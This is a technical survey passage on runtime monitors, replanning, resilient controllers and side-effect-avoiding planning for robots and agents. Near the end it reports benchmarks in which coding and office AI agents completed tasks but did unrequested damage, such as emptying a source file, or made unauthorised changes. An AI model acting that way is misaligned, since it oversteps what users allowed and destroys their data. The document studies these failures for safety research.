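De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the robot observes every exogenous event, but acknowledge that agents usually see only the effects. For example, after the dog Fido eats a sandwich, the robot sees only that the sandwich is no longer on the table. They suggest inventing an artificial event for each fact the robot can observe, whose only effect is to change that fact. The robot can then explain any change it observes, but it still can't detect an event that changes none of these facts.

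Soutchanski's *High-level Robot Programming and Program Execution* later described a monitor that compares measured effects with expected ones before each action. The monitor can also take time into account, because an action may have the expected effect but finish too late for the robot to meet a deadline later in the program.

### Deriving the monitor from the model

Designers cannot list every possible outcome for a system that changes continuously, such as a water tank. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016; first published in 2014) presents a method for monitoring such systems. The designer describes the controller and the physics in a *hybrid program*, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations, and proves that every run is safe. A theorem prover then derives the monitor from the same program.

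In their main example, a controller sets the flow $f$ into a tank with maximum level $m$. Negative flow drains the tank. The controller runs at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds, and when the level is $x$ it may choose any flow that satisfies

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}$$

At the highest permitted flow, the level can rise by at most $m-x$ before the controller runs again, so the tank cannot overflow.

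A monitor that only checked whether the level was below $m$ would raise the alarm after the tank had overflowed. The ModelPlex monitor instead takes two consecutive measurements and checks whether the model could have got from one to the other. If $P$ is one pass through the program and a plus sign marks the later values, the condition is

$$\langle P \rangle\,(x = x^+ \wedge f = f^+ \wedge t = t^+)$$

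The angle brackets mean that at least one run of $P$ ends in a state that satisfies the formula. This condition is the continuous counterpart of $o \in R(s,a)$, but evaluating it directly would take too long while the system is running. The theorem prover therefore simplifies it in advance:

1. It replaces the controller's choice with the statement that some permitted flow $f$ exists.
2. It solves the differential equation. After time $T$, the level is $x + fT$.
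3. It substitutes the measured flow $f^+$ and time $t^+$ for the unknown $f$ and $T$.

Only arithmetic remains:

$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon} \;\wedge\; x^+ = x + f^+t^+ \;\wedge\; x \ge 0 \;\wedge\; x^+ \ge 0 \;\wedge\; 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose the maximum level is 1, the controller runs every 2 seconds, and the current level is 0.5. The controller may choose a flow of up to 0.25. If it chooses 0.2, the level after 2 seconds should be 0.9. A reading of 0.95 sets off the alarm, although the tank has not overflowed.

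Deriving the formula by proof prevents mistakes that are easy to make by hand. For example, the program resets its clock to zero before the water flows, so a designer might write $t^+ = 0$ and forget that the clock then runs.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that the latest measured state is safe if the designer has proved the model safe, the first measured state meets the starting conditions of that proof, and every pair of consecutive measurements passes these checks. The program can repeat its loop any number of times, so if it can get from the first state to the second and from the second to the third, it can also get from the first to the third. All the measured states therefore lie on one run of the model, and the safety proof covers every run.

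This theorem concerns only the current run up to the latest measurement, whereas the transfer condition for strong plans concerns every run the real system might have. The theorem can therefore apply even if the model is wrong about situations that have not arisen.

### Monitoring the model, the controller and the near future

ModelPlex produces three monitors, which run at different points in each cycle:

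- The *model monitor* runs before the controller and checks the last two measurements, as described above. It can detect a leak or a faulty valve.
- The *controller monitor* runs after the controller has chosen an action but before the system carries it out. It checks whether the verified model allows that action, so engineers can use a controller that nobody has verified.
- The *prediction monitor* checks whether the chosen action will stay safe until the next cycle even if the physics deviates from the model by a limited amount.

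The prediction monitor is necessary because the model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. Suppose the tank's level is 0.5 and a disturbance can add up to 0.05 to the flow. A flow of 0.25 passes the controller monitor, but the level could reach $0.5 + 2(0.25+0.05) = 1.1$. The prediction monitor would therefore allow a flow of at most 0.2. This monitor needs a limit on the disturbance, because no controller can guarantee safety if the physics may deviate arbitrarily between measurements.

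Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a controller monitor and a model monitor. After 4 seconds the controller chose an unsafe flow, and the controller monitor replaced it with a safe action. Between 12 and 14 seconds an unexpected disturbance added 0.05 to the flow. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, early enough for a fallback controller to keep the tank from overflowing. The controller monitor alone would have missed the disturbance, because the controller's output was correct.

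They also derived monitors for models of cars, a ground robot and the European train control system. The table gives the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in each monitor. A dash means they reported no result.

| Case study | Controller monitor, older tool | Controller monitor, newer tool | Time with newer tool | Model monitor, older tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 20 | 12 | 0.3 s | 32 |
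| Cruise control | 84 | 78 | 3.3 s | 1,111 |
| Ground robot | 121 | 108 | 23.4 s | – |
| Speed limit | 2,452 | 163 | 2.1 s | 19,850 |
| Train control | 153 | – | – | – |

The older tool relied on unverified software to simplify the monitors and then had to check them again, which took more than 1,000 seconds for the cruise control and the robot. The newer tool does not need this second check.

Most of these results concern controller monitors, which detect faulty decisions but not when the world has departed from the model. Mitsch and Platzer derived model monitors for only three of the systems and a prediction monitor only for the water tank. The newer tool could not yet handle some of the differential equations and inequalities that the other systems required.

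### Sensor error and missing variables

The equation $x^+ = x + f^+t^+$ almost never holds exactly for real measurements. A monitor that required exact equality would raise constant false alarms, so the designer has to include the expected errors in the model. If the sensor may be wrong by up to $u$, the controller must assume the level is $u$ higher than the reading. The monitor checks whether errors within the stated limits could explain the measurements. The theorem still holds because the designer proves the larger model safe, but the monitor no longer detects deviations small enough to look like sensor error.

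If the error exceeds the stated limit, a run can pass every check and still be unsafe. Suppose the designer assumes a perfect sensor, but the sensor always reads 0.1 too low. At a true level of 0.5, it reads 0.4, so the controller may choose a flow of 0.3. Two seconds later the true level is 1.1 and the tank has overflowed, but the sensor reads 1.0, as the model predicts. The monitor detects nothing wrong because it compares one reading with the next, which cancels out a constant error.

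The theorem also requires measuring every variable that the model changes. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend the method to systems that a monitor can observe only through uncertain sensors and that do not respond exactly to commands. They prove that these systems stay safe if a fallback controller reacts to the monitor's alarms.

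The basic theorem assumes that variables outside the model stay constant, but Mitsch and Platzer prove that they may change freely if the model, the safety condition and the monitor do not mention them. For instance, the water's temperature can change without affecting the proof that the tank doesn't overflow. If an omitted variable affects one that the monitor measures, the monitor may detect the effect. A second pipe missing from the model would show up as an unexplained rise in the water level.

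### Warnings that come early enough

An alarm is most useful while the agent can still prevent the damage. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) makes early warning a requirement for systems such as self-driving cars, whose designers may not know which people and objects will be around, let alone how they will behave. The designer analyses the system and its sensors to find assumptions under which the system works correctly, rather than trying to model everything. The system must be able to check these assumptions quickly, and they should fail well before the system does.

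In Seshia's example, a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second past a line of slower cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. A laser sensor measures their positions and speeds up to 300 metres away. Seshia assumes the self-driving car needs 40 metres and 2 seconds to stop, so it is safe for the moment if the nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and the next one at less than 0.5. The other three cars are beyond the braking distance. The self-driving car rechecks these limits every few milliseconds.

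These figures understate the braking time. A car that brakes steadily from 20 metres per second to a stop in 40 metres takes 4 seconds, not 2. A neighbouring car therefore has more time to drift into its path, so the safe limit on sideways speed is lower for a car near the end of the braking distance. A monitor using Seshia's limits might fail to warn when it should. Seshia remarks that deriving the limits by hand is tedious even in this simple case, and proposes having programs do it.

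One such program starts with a controller that cannot always succeed and works out every way the environment could make it fail. It then looks for the environment's moves that lead to failure and forbids them at least a chosen number of steps in advance. Seshia demonstrates this with a car that has to keep another car in view on a road of ten cells, where a third car can get between them and block the view. The program finds three combinations of moves to watch for, each at least one step before the car might lose sight of the one it is following, so that the human driver can take over.

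The method does not yet scale to large problems, and it uses a very simple model of the sensors. It also doesn't remove the limits of the vocabulary. It allows for unknown objects around the system only if they affect its sensor readings. A self-driving car whose sensor could not detect a cyclist would have the same problem as the traffic lights at Smith's junction. Torfah, Junges and colleagues describe VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for designing and testing systems with machine-learning components, and use monitors to keep such systems within environments they can handle.

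### False alarms and outcomes that keep recurring

Even a small rate of false alarms can make a monitor hard to use. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of 200-step runs include at least one. If real discrepancies occur once in 10,000 steps and the monitor catches all of them, it raises about ten false alarms for every correct one. Loosening the check reduces false alarms but also causes the monitor to miss more real discrepancies.

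The basic monitor can also miss an obvious failure. If *purge* has stopped working but "disk full" is one of its listed outcomes, the agent can run it 50 times without success and the monitor will never raise an alarm, because every result is on the list.

The designer has to add an assumption to detect this, such as that a working purge frees some space at least half the time, independently of earlier attempts. A working purge would then fail ten times in a row with a probability of at most $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%, so the monitor can reasonably raise an alarm after the tenth failure.

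Saraç and a co-author at IST Austria study how assumptions affect monitoring in general, and show that an assumption can make it possible to monitor a property that no monitor could otherwise check. The assumption may be false, so Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2021) build monitors that check whether the run obeys the assumptions as well as evaluating a temporal-logic formula. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) is part of the research on what a monitor can conclude about such formulas from a finite run.

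### Monitoring several language-model agents

Monitoring becomes harder when several agents work at the same time, because their separate logs may not show which events influenced which. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) addresses this problem for language model agents. An event's causal past is the set of earlier events that could have influenced it.

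Suppose one agent moves reports to the archive, and another purges the disk only after receiving a message that the disk is full. To verify that the second agent followed this rule, the monitor has to check that the message reached it before the purge. Even if a log shows that the first agent found the disk full at 10:00 and the second purged it at 10:01, the message may not have arrived until 10:02.

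Such a check shows what information the agents exchanged, but not whether it was true. If the first agent reports a full disk without looking, the second can follow the rule and still delete files for no reason. To catch this, the monitor would need its own reading of the disk's free space.

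## What can the agent do once its model has been shown wrong?

After a discrepancy, most systems *replan*, which means making a new plan from the state the agent now observes. This works well after an accident that leaves the report in its original place.

### Replanning with the same model

Replanning changes the starting state but not the outcome model. If the agent lacks a permission that the model does not mention, a failed *move* leaves it with the same planning problem, so the planner chooses *move* again. Ciolek and colleagues ask why a system should keep reasoning with a model that has just proved wrong.

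How many times the agent should retry depends on how common lasting obstacles are. Suppose one archive in 100 has a lasting obstacle, and a *move* to an archive without one fails by accident 10% of the time, independently of earlier attempts. The probability of a lasting obstacle is then about 9% after one failure, 50% after two, and 91% after three. One retry is sensible, but by the third failure the agent should look for a cause. An outcome model has no probabilities, so the designer would have to supply these figures separately.

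The simplest correction is to add the observed result $o$ to the list for the action that produced it:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) \cup \{o\}$$

If there is a second network, the planner may now choose it. Otherwise the correction changes little, because the remaining strong-cyclic plan also has the agent retry *move*.

An agent that adds every surprise to its model can be surprised only a finite number of times, provided that its variables can describe each surprise, because each one adds a new combination of state, action and result. The archive model has four states and two actions, so there are $4 \times 2 \times 4 = 32$ combinations. The model already lists four of them, so at most 28 surprises remain. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are more than a million combinations for each action. A single surprise that leads to a dead end is enough to make the task fail.

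Replanning does not help in a dead end. If the dropped connection destroyed the only copy of the report, no plan can archive it, and a good planner can only report that the goal is unreachable. *Interleaving Execution and Planning for Nondeterministic, Partially Observable Domains* (Bertoli, Cimatti and Traverso, 2004) presents an algorithm that alternates between planning and acting and always stops, either because the agent reaches the goal or because the algorithm detects that progress towards it is no longer guaranteed. This prevents endless replanning when the model is correct, but a missing permission that the model does not account for would still lead the algorithm to wrong conclusions.

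### Working out what happened

In May 2005, NASA's Opportunity rover was crossing a dune on Mars when its operators noticed that it was moving less than expected. Although they could not fully see its surroundings, they concluded that it was stuck in loose soil, planned its escape and continued the mission. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) describes an algorithm that automatically looks for such explanations.

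The agent's model contains facts that it cannot observe, such as whether there is a sand pit, and events that occur as soon as their preconditions hold. At first the agent assumes that all the hidden facts are false. When an observation contradicts its account of the past, the algorithm can change the account in three ways:

- It can add an event that the agent did not observe.
- It can remove an event that the agent had assumed, and look for the precondition that was missing.
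- It can assume that a hidden fact was true from the start.

One change may create a new contradiction, so the algorithm keeps making changes until the account is consistent. It prefers accounts that need the fewest changes. Suppose a rover tries to drive from one location to the next, but observes that it has not moved. The algorithm removes the event "the rover moves". The rover can move only if there is no pit at its location, so the algorithm assumes that there was a pit there all along. The planner can now have the rover dig itself out, which takes a lot of energy. Without the explanation, it might have the rover try to drive again.

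Molineaux and colleagues compared this agent with a version that also replanned after every surprise but did not look for explanations. They ran both on 25 random problems with rovers and 25 with satellites. The rovers faced hidden sand, pits and wind, and the satellites could suffer fuel leaks, motor faults and damage from supernovae. The agent that looked for explanations achieved 78.7% of its goals with the rovers, compared with 65.3% for the other version, and 76.0% with the satellites, compared with 52.5%. When hidden hazards were three times as common for the rovers, both versions did worse, but the explaining agent achieved about 50% more goals than the other.

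In these tests, the true cause was always on the agent's list of possible events, so the results show how useful a diagnosis is when the designer has modelled the cause but the agent cannot see it.

Several explanations often fit the same observation. If the report is missing after a *move*, the connection may have dropped or another user may have deleted the file. Thielscher's approach to failed actions ranks possible causes, so a robot considers a closed door before a broken motor. Molineaux and colleagues' agent adopts one of the shortest explanations and revises it if later observations contradict it.

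### Learning a new event

If no explanation fits, Molineaux and colleagues' agent drops its account of the past and starts a new one from the latest observation. It does not add new kinds of event to its model, and the researchers leave incomplete event models to future work.

The archive example shows why learning an event is difficult. Suppose the disk keeps filling up after a purge, and no event in the model can fill it. The agent can observe the effect, since "space free" becomes "disk full", but it cannot observe the precondition, so it doesn't know whether the event can happen only at night, only during a backup, or at any time.

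If the model has ten yes-or-no facts, an event's precondition may require each fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, which gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible preconditions. After the event happens once, the precondition can only require each fact to have the value it had at that moment or ignore it, so $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possibilities remain. Further occurrences under different conditions reduce the number. Occasions when the disk did not fill up rule out possibilities only if the event always happens when its precondition holds, not if another user merely might fill the disk then.

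A cautious agent would choose the weakest precondition and assume that the disk may fill up at any time. This allows for every case in which the disk really does fill up, but leaves the agent with fewer strong plans.

### Several models with different goals

Diagnosis and learning begin after the surprise. In *multi-tier planning*, the designer prepares for surprises in advance by writing several outcome models and giving each its own goal. The models form the ranking described earlier, from less to more idealised, and all have the same variables, actions and action preconditions.

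In Ciolek and colleagues' corridor example, the robot starts at its base, at one end of a row of three cells. It can walk one cell at a time or run from the base to the far end in one step.

| Model | Possible results of walking | Possible results of running | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | moves | arrives | far end, unscratched and unbroken |
| Middle | moves, perhaps with a scratch | arrives, perhaps with a scratch | far end, unbroken |
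| Pessimistic | moves, perhaps with a scratch, or gets scratched without moving | arrives, perhaps with a scratch, or breaks | base, unbroken |

The robot begins with the optimistic model. After each action, it checks whether its current model allows the result. If not, it switches to the most optimistic model that allows it and pursues that model's goal. If the robot moves but gets scratched, it switches to the middle model and continues to the far end. If it gets scratched without moving, it switches to the pessimistic model and returns to its base.

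A solution consists of one policy for each model. Each policy must achieve its model's goal from every state in which the robot might switch to that model. Running is the quickest route in the optimistic model, but in the pessimistic model it may break the robot, and a broken robot cannot achieve any of the three goals. The robot must therefore walk from the start, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

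If a walk from the middle cell fails, the robot has to walk back to its base, and in the pessimistic model that walk may fail too. The robot can try again, so the policy for this model is strong-cyclic and relies on fairness.

The archiving agent could use two models. In the optimistic one, the connection never drops, and the goal is to archive the report. In the pessimistic one, the connection may drop at any time, and the goal is only that a complete report exists somewhere. If *move* deletes each part of the report as soon as that part is sent, a dropped connection makes even the weaker goal impossible, so the planner must reject *move* from the start. If the agent can instead copy the report, check the copy and then delete the original, it will, even though this takes more steps.

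### Solving all the models at once

A planner could solve the models separately, but it would then have to make sure that the policies fit together. Ciolek and colleagues combine them into a single nondeterministic problem, with extra variables that record which model the agent is using. The planner treats each action as follows:

1. It applies the action with the outcomes from the current model and one additional outcome, "something else happened".
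2. If something else happened, it applies a second version of the action, which has the outcomes from all the models.
3. It finds the most optimistic model that allows the result. If the current model allows it, the agent continues. Otherwise, the agent switches.

The agent solves the combined problem when it achieves the goal of whichever model it is using at that point. The number of extra variables grows linearly with the number of models, and the number of extra actions grows quadratically.

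The planner treats the first version of each action as fair and the second as unfair. If both were fair, it could have the robot repeat an action until something went wrong, to get an easier goal.

Finding the right model in the third step takes some care, because different effects can have the same result. Let $\text{Eff}_D(a)$ be the effects of action $a$ in model $D$. The model explains an observed effect $E$ if

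$$\bigvee_{E' \in \text{Eff}_D(a)} \; \bigwedge_{l \in E \triangle E'} l$$

was true before the action. Here $E \triangle E'$ contains the facts that appear in only one of the two effects. The condition means that these facts already held, so they made no difference. For example, if a robot that already has a scratch walks and gets scratched again, the optimistic model explains the result.

This can trap the robot. If it starts with a scratch, it can never achieve the optimistic goal, but as long as walking works, it never observes anything that would make it switch to another model. The planner correctly reports that this version of the problem has no solution. The problem became solvable again when Ciolek and colleagues removed "unscratched" from the optimistic goal.

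Ciolek and colleagues tested the method with FOND-SAT, the only available planner they knew of that could handle fair and unfair actions together. FOND-SAT took about 600 seconds to produce a policy with 29 states for this very small problem. In preliminary tests, telling the planner that the agent never returns to a more optimistic model made it about 30% faster. They present the experiment as a demonstration and say that practical use will require better planners.

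The agent cannot return to a more optimistic model after somebody fixes a temporary fault. The designer may write two models that are pessimistic about different things, so each allows results that the other rules out. If both allow an unexpected result, the agent has to guess between them, and if it guesses wrong, it can only switch to a model more pessimistic than either. If even the most pessimistic model does not allow a result, the agent has no policy for it. All the models use the same vocabulary, so none can represent what it leaves out.

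### Surviving brief violations

A controller can sometimes keep its original guarantees after the environment briefly violates an assumption. Bloem and colleagues point out that this is rarely possible if the assumption fails completely, because designers usually add assumptions only when they need them.

The $k$-resilient controllers described earlier tolerate up to $k$ violations between recovery periods. Unlike plans with a fault budget, they don't limit the total number of violations. The idea comes from *Rapid recovery for systems with scarce faults*, by Huang, Peled and colleagues, and Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu later adapted it to violated assumptions. *DCSYNTH* (2017) defines a recovery period precisely as at least $b$ consecutive steps without a violation.

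Suppose $k = 2$ and $b = 5$. If violations occur at steps 3, 4, 12 and 13, seven quiet steps separate the second violation from the third, so the controller must keep its guarantees. If they occur at steps 3, 4 and 8, only three quiet steps come before the last violation, so it counts as a third in the same group and the controller no longer has to keep its guarantees.

Making a controller resilient to violations of one assumption may make it less resilient to violations of another. According to Bloem and colleagues, Ehlers and Topcu's method gives the designer every combination of resilience levels in which resilience to one assumption's violation cannot be improved without reducing resilience to another's. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) is about controllers that withstand as many unmodelled disturbances as possible, and describes a trade-off between their resilience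 and the quality of their behaviour.

Calculating the number of tolerable violations can also expose a mistake in a specification. Ehlers and Raman give the example of a delivery robot that must avoid an obstacle one cell from its destination and assumes that it always moves in the direction it chooses. The designer would expect it to tolerate one wrong movement, but an automated analysis found that it could tolerate five. When Ehlers and Raman added a further guarantee to the specification, the number fell to one.

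Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, instead build recovery steps into the controller, which let it make progress after a violation whenever possible. According to Bloem and colleagues, a $k$-resilient controller chooses its normal behaviour so that it can tolerate more violations, whereas recovery steps are added to a controller that takes no such precautions.

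### Giving a robot new skills

If a violation is permanent, the agent needs a new specification. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a robot that changes its assumptions while it works and then looks for new ways to complete its task. In one example, the robot must drive through an aisle to a loading area. It assumes an obstacle in a nearby walkway will stay there, but the obstacle moves into the aisle.

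The program first relaxes the violated assumption by replacing $\Box\psi$ with $\Box(\psi \vee \omega)$, where $\omega$ describes the state before the surprise, what the robot was doing, and the state afterwards. This permits the observed event, much as adding it to a list of possible outcomes would. The robot can then no longer guarantee that it will complete its task, because its only skill takes it through the aisle. The program searches for a new skill by randomly changing the conditions and results of existing ones, and finds a route through the walkway. A motion planner has to confirm that the robot can drive this route.

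Meng and Kress-Gazit tested the method on a real robot that carried a cup between two tables. They caused three violations in a single run.

| Violation | Time to relax the assumption | Time to find new skills | Time to compute a new strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stone occupies the place where the robot meant to put a block | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s |
| The cup becomes empty on the way | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s |
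| A cone blocks the robot's path | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s |

The robot put the block where the stone had been, took the empty cup back and drove around the cone. An earlier method by Wong and colleagues would need a person's help in such cases. In the aisle example, somebody would have to supply the assumption that the obstacle keeps moving out of the way, and the robot would then wait for it to move.

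Because $\omega$ describes a single event so precisely, the relaxed assumption allows very little. If the obstacle later made the same movement while the robot was somewhere else, the monitor would report another violation. The new route also relies on the obstacle staying in the aisle, even though the obstacle has just moved. The method cannot help if the obstacle enters the aisle when the robot is already there, because by then the robot has broken its rule against sharing a region with an obstacle. The method also cannot correct a faulty motor controller.

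### Weakening a specification as little as possible

Changing a specification can remove more than necessary. In Georgescu and colleagues' example of a shared channel, the designer assumed that nobody would ever lock it. After somebody did, an earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked channel. Assuming instead that the channel always becomes available again eventually would have let the controller keep all its guarantees.

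Another of their examples is a pump in a mine. It must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The designer assumed that high water and methane never occur together, but then they do. A program that only removes formulas until a controller exists has to drop one of the two rules, and the resulting controller keeps the pump either always on or always off. Changing one rule to "run when the water is high and there is no methane" preserves much more of the original purpose.

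Georgescu and colleagues' learning program makes such changes by adding a condition to a rule, adding an alternative way to satisfy it, or changing "immediately" to "eventually". If the controller has no guaranteed strategy under the relaxed assumptions, the program identifies how the environment could defeat the controller and weakens the guarantees to allow for this. It repeats these steps until a controller exists.

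They compared the learning program with one that only removes formulas, using five examples: the shared channel, the mine pump, a lift and two sets of traffic lights. By their criteria, the learning program produced a better specification every time, and they report that it always preserved all the original guarantees. That is hard to reconcile with the mine pump example, because the pump cannot be both on and off when high water and methane occur together. Their discussion of the search also mentions weakened guarantees for that example.

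Georgescu and colleagues' criteria favour strong guarantees and, if the guarantees are equal, strong assumptions. They worry that a program might weaken an assumption in the wrong direction after one surprise, and then have to give up a guarantee after the next. The field usually prefers weak assumptions, because a controller with weaker assumptions works in more environments. Keeping assumptions strong also makes another violation more likely.

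For the mine pump, the program examined more than 4,500 specifications before selecting one. Georgescu and colleagues say the method is too slow to use while a system is running. Engineers would have to predict likely violations and prepare a new specification for each, so the method, like multi-tier planning, depends on the designer's foresight.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A physical system, such as a tank being filled, keeps changing while a program looks for a diagnosis or a new plan. Control engineers therefore often combine a sophisticated controller with a simple one that only has to keep the system safe. In this *Simplex* design, the sophisticated controller normally operates the system, and a switch hands control to the simple one when a monitor detects danger. The fallback controller that kept Mitsch and Platzer's simulated water tank from overflowing had the same role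 as the simple controller.

Let $F$ be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The switch should allow an action $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$R(s,a) \subseteq F$$

This ensures that the fallback can still take over after any listed result of the action. An unlisted result may take the system outside $F$, where it is too late to switch to the fallback.

In the earlier tank example, the maximum level was 1, and the alarm sounded at 0.95 with the water rising by 0.225 per second. Suppose the fallback opens a drain that takes one second to work. The water keeps rising at the same rate during that second, so the level reaches $0.95 + 0.225 = 1.175$ and the tank overflows. With this drain, the fallback must take over at 0.775 or below. If the drain took only 0.2 seconds to work, the level would reach 0.995, and the fallback would succeed.

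Calculating $F$ also relies on a model, which has to be correct after the surprise. If the water rose because the drain was blocked, the fault that triggered the alarm also disables the fallback. A fallback is therefore most useful if it depends on few assumptions and shares as few as possible with the main controller. The archiving agent could restore the report from a backup, but only if it made the backup before the first *move* and can reach it without the connection that failed.

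### Which guarantees survive?

Once an outcome missing from the model occurs, the original strong plan no longer guarantees anything about the rest of the run. Other guarantees may still apply, each under its own conditions.

| Response | What the agent can still guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Replanning | the goal, if a new strong plan exists | no further unlisted outcomes on the new route |
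| Diagnosis, then replanning | the goal, if a new strong plan exists | the explanation is correct, and no further unlisted outcomes occur |
| Multi-tier planning | the goal of the current model | no later result falls outside that model; otherwise, a more pessimistic goal |
| $k$-resilient control | the original guarantees | few enough violations, with long enough recovery periods |
| A relaxed specification | the guarantees that remain in it | the relaxed assumptions hold, and the new controller is ready in time |
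| A fallback controller | safety | the system is still in $F$, and the fallback's model is correct |

None of these guarantees covers damage done before the monitor detects the problem. Replanning, diagnosis and relaxed specifications affect only what the agent does afterwards. Multi-tier planning, resilient control and a well-designed switch can prevent some damage because they rule out risky actions in advance. For example, the robot in the corridor never runs, but only because the designer listed a broken robot as a possible result in the pessimistic model.

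## Why are promises to avoid harm more exposed to omissions than promises to reach a goal?

A designer may also want the planner to prove that a plan does no damage on the way to its goal. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), named after Isaac Asimov's fictional law forbidding robots to injure people, showed how an ordinary planner could do this. In one of its examples, a user tells a software agent to reduce disk use to below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

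### Constraints on what a plan may disturb

Weld and Etzioni's stricter constraint, *dont-disturb*, protects a condition $C$ at every step of a plan. For the disk, $C(f)$ could be "file $f$ still exists or is on the backup tape". A plan of $n$ actions satisfies the constraint if, for every file $f$ and every step $j$ from 1 to $n$,

$$C(f) \text{ true at the start} \;\Rightarrow\; C(f) \text{ true after step } j$$

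The agent must not cause new violations but need not repair old ones. Two such constraints can never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies both.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's listed effects with each constraint. If it finds a possible violation, it has four options:

- *Disavow*: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage.
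- *Confront*: the effect occurs only under a certain condition, so the planner makes sure the condition is false when the agent acts.
- *Evade*: the planner makes another part of the constraint true, for example by copying the file to tape first.
- *Refuse*: the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

When the agent considers deleting a paper that is not on the tape, it cannot disavow the effect, because the paper exists at the start. Nor can it confront the effect, because deletion always removes the file. It has to back up the paper first or leave it alone.

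The weaker constraint, *restore*, requires only that the condition hold again when the plan ends. For example, an agent that decompresses old mail to search it should compress it again afterwards. The planner first finds a plan for the original goal, then adds cleanup goals and drops any it cannot achieve. It does not go back and revise the original plan, so it can leave changes in place that a different plan would have avoided.

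Dont-disturb constraints take priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over restore constraints. The agent therefore refuses an order to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting valuable files, but it obeys if it only has to leave a file uncompressed.

Weld and Etzioni state the assumptions behind these guarantees:

- The agent has complete and correct information about the initial state.
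- Only the agent changes the world.
- Nothing can interrupt an action, and each action has a single, completely predictable result.
- Each action's description lists every fact that the action changes.

A designer can relax the second and third assumptions, as described earlier, by listing exogenous events and several outcomes for each action. The planner must then check the constraint against every listed outcome, but it still relies on the last assumption, that the lists are complete.

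### Why a missing effect passes the test

Planners normally assume that an action changes only the facts its description mentions. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, calls this the frame assumption.

Because of this assumption, a planner can prove that a plan reaches its goal only if a listed effect makes the goal true. To prove that the plan does no harm, it only has to check that no listed effect causes harm. If the designer forgets to list that *move* puts the report in the archive, the planner finds no plan, and the designer soon notices the mistake. But if the designer forgets to list that *move* can overwrite another file, the planner accepts the plan.

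In the archive example, the model had no variable for last year's report. Suppose the designer adds one, along with a dont-disturb constraint to protect the report, but does not change the description of *move*. The planner checks the listed effects of *move* against the constraint and finds no conflict. Because the planner assumes that *move* has no unlisted effects, it takes this as proof that the report is safe, but the agent then overwrites the report.

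To prevent the loss, the designer has to include the variable, the constraint and the effect. If the model records that *move* destroys any file of the same name, the planner can protect the old report by renaming it first.

Promises to reach a goal can also rely on facts staying unchanged. A plan to purge the disk and then move the report works only if the free space is still there for the second step. But a goal usually depends on few facts, while a promise to avoid harm depends on everything that people value. Suppose that, for each fact a proof relies on, there is an independent 1% chance that the designer overlooked some way the plan changes it. A proof that relies on three facts then has a 97% chance of being free of such mistakes, but a proof that protects 200 facts has only a 13% chance.

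Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the same imbalance in reward functions, which score an agent's behaviour numerically. They separate the part of a reward that concerns the task from the rest. Designers build an agent for a particular task, so they can anticipate most of what matters for that task. The other part is more prone to error because it has to cover everything undesirable that could happen beyond the task.

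Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues from information theory that any specification of harm must be incomplete, because it always contains less information about harm than the concept itself does. Mathematically, this is true exactly when some uncertainty about what counts as harm remains after reading the specification, so the inequality restates the difficulty more than it explains it.

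People also notice a missed goal sooner than they notice harm. Anyone can check the archive for the new report, but nobody will look for last year's until they need it. Language-model agents do not prove anything about their plans, but recent tests of them show how much a check of the goal can miss. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 150 harmless requests and tested each result for success and for one particular kind of damage. One user wanted a script that appends one file to another and still works if run twice. The agent's script avoided adding the text twice by emptying the source file.

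On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage in question. Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which weaker agents had already succeeded and done harm, so these rates do not measure how often agents do damage in ordinary work. They also exclude any damage that the tests were not designed to detect.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a lower rate for office work with email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models reached the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs. In 12.8% of these successful runs, the agent also made a change the user had not authorised. Many of these requests were ambiguous, and the agent should have asked what the user meant. On the unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%.

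### How many harmful plans remain

Checking plans for harm is useful even if the model leaves some harms out. Suppose 30% of the plans that would reach a goal are harmful, and the model records the harm in 80% of those. Out of 100 plans, the planner rejects 24 harmful ones and accepts 76, of which 70 are harmless and 6 are harmful. If it picks one of the accepted plans at random, the probability that the plan is harmful is

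$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.20}{1 - 0.30 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.06}{0.76} \approx 7.9\%$$

The constraint reduces the risk from 30% to 7.9%. If the model recorded 95% of the harms, the risk would fall to about 2.1%.

Any harmful plan that passes the check causes harm that the model omits, so checking it again with the same model would find nothing wrong.

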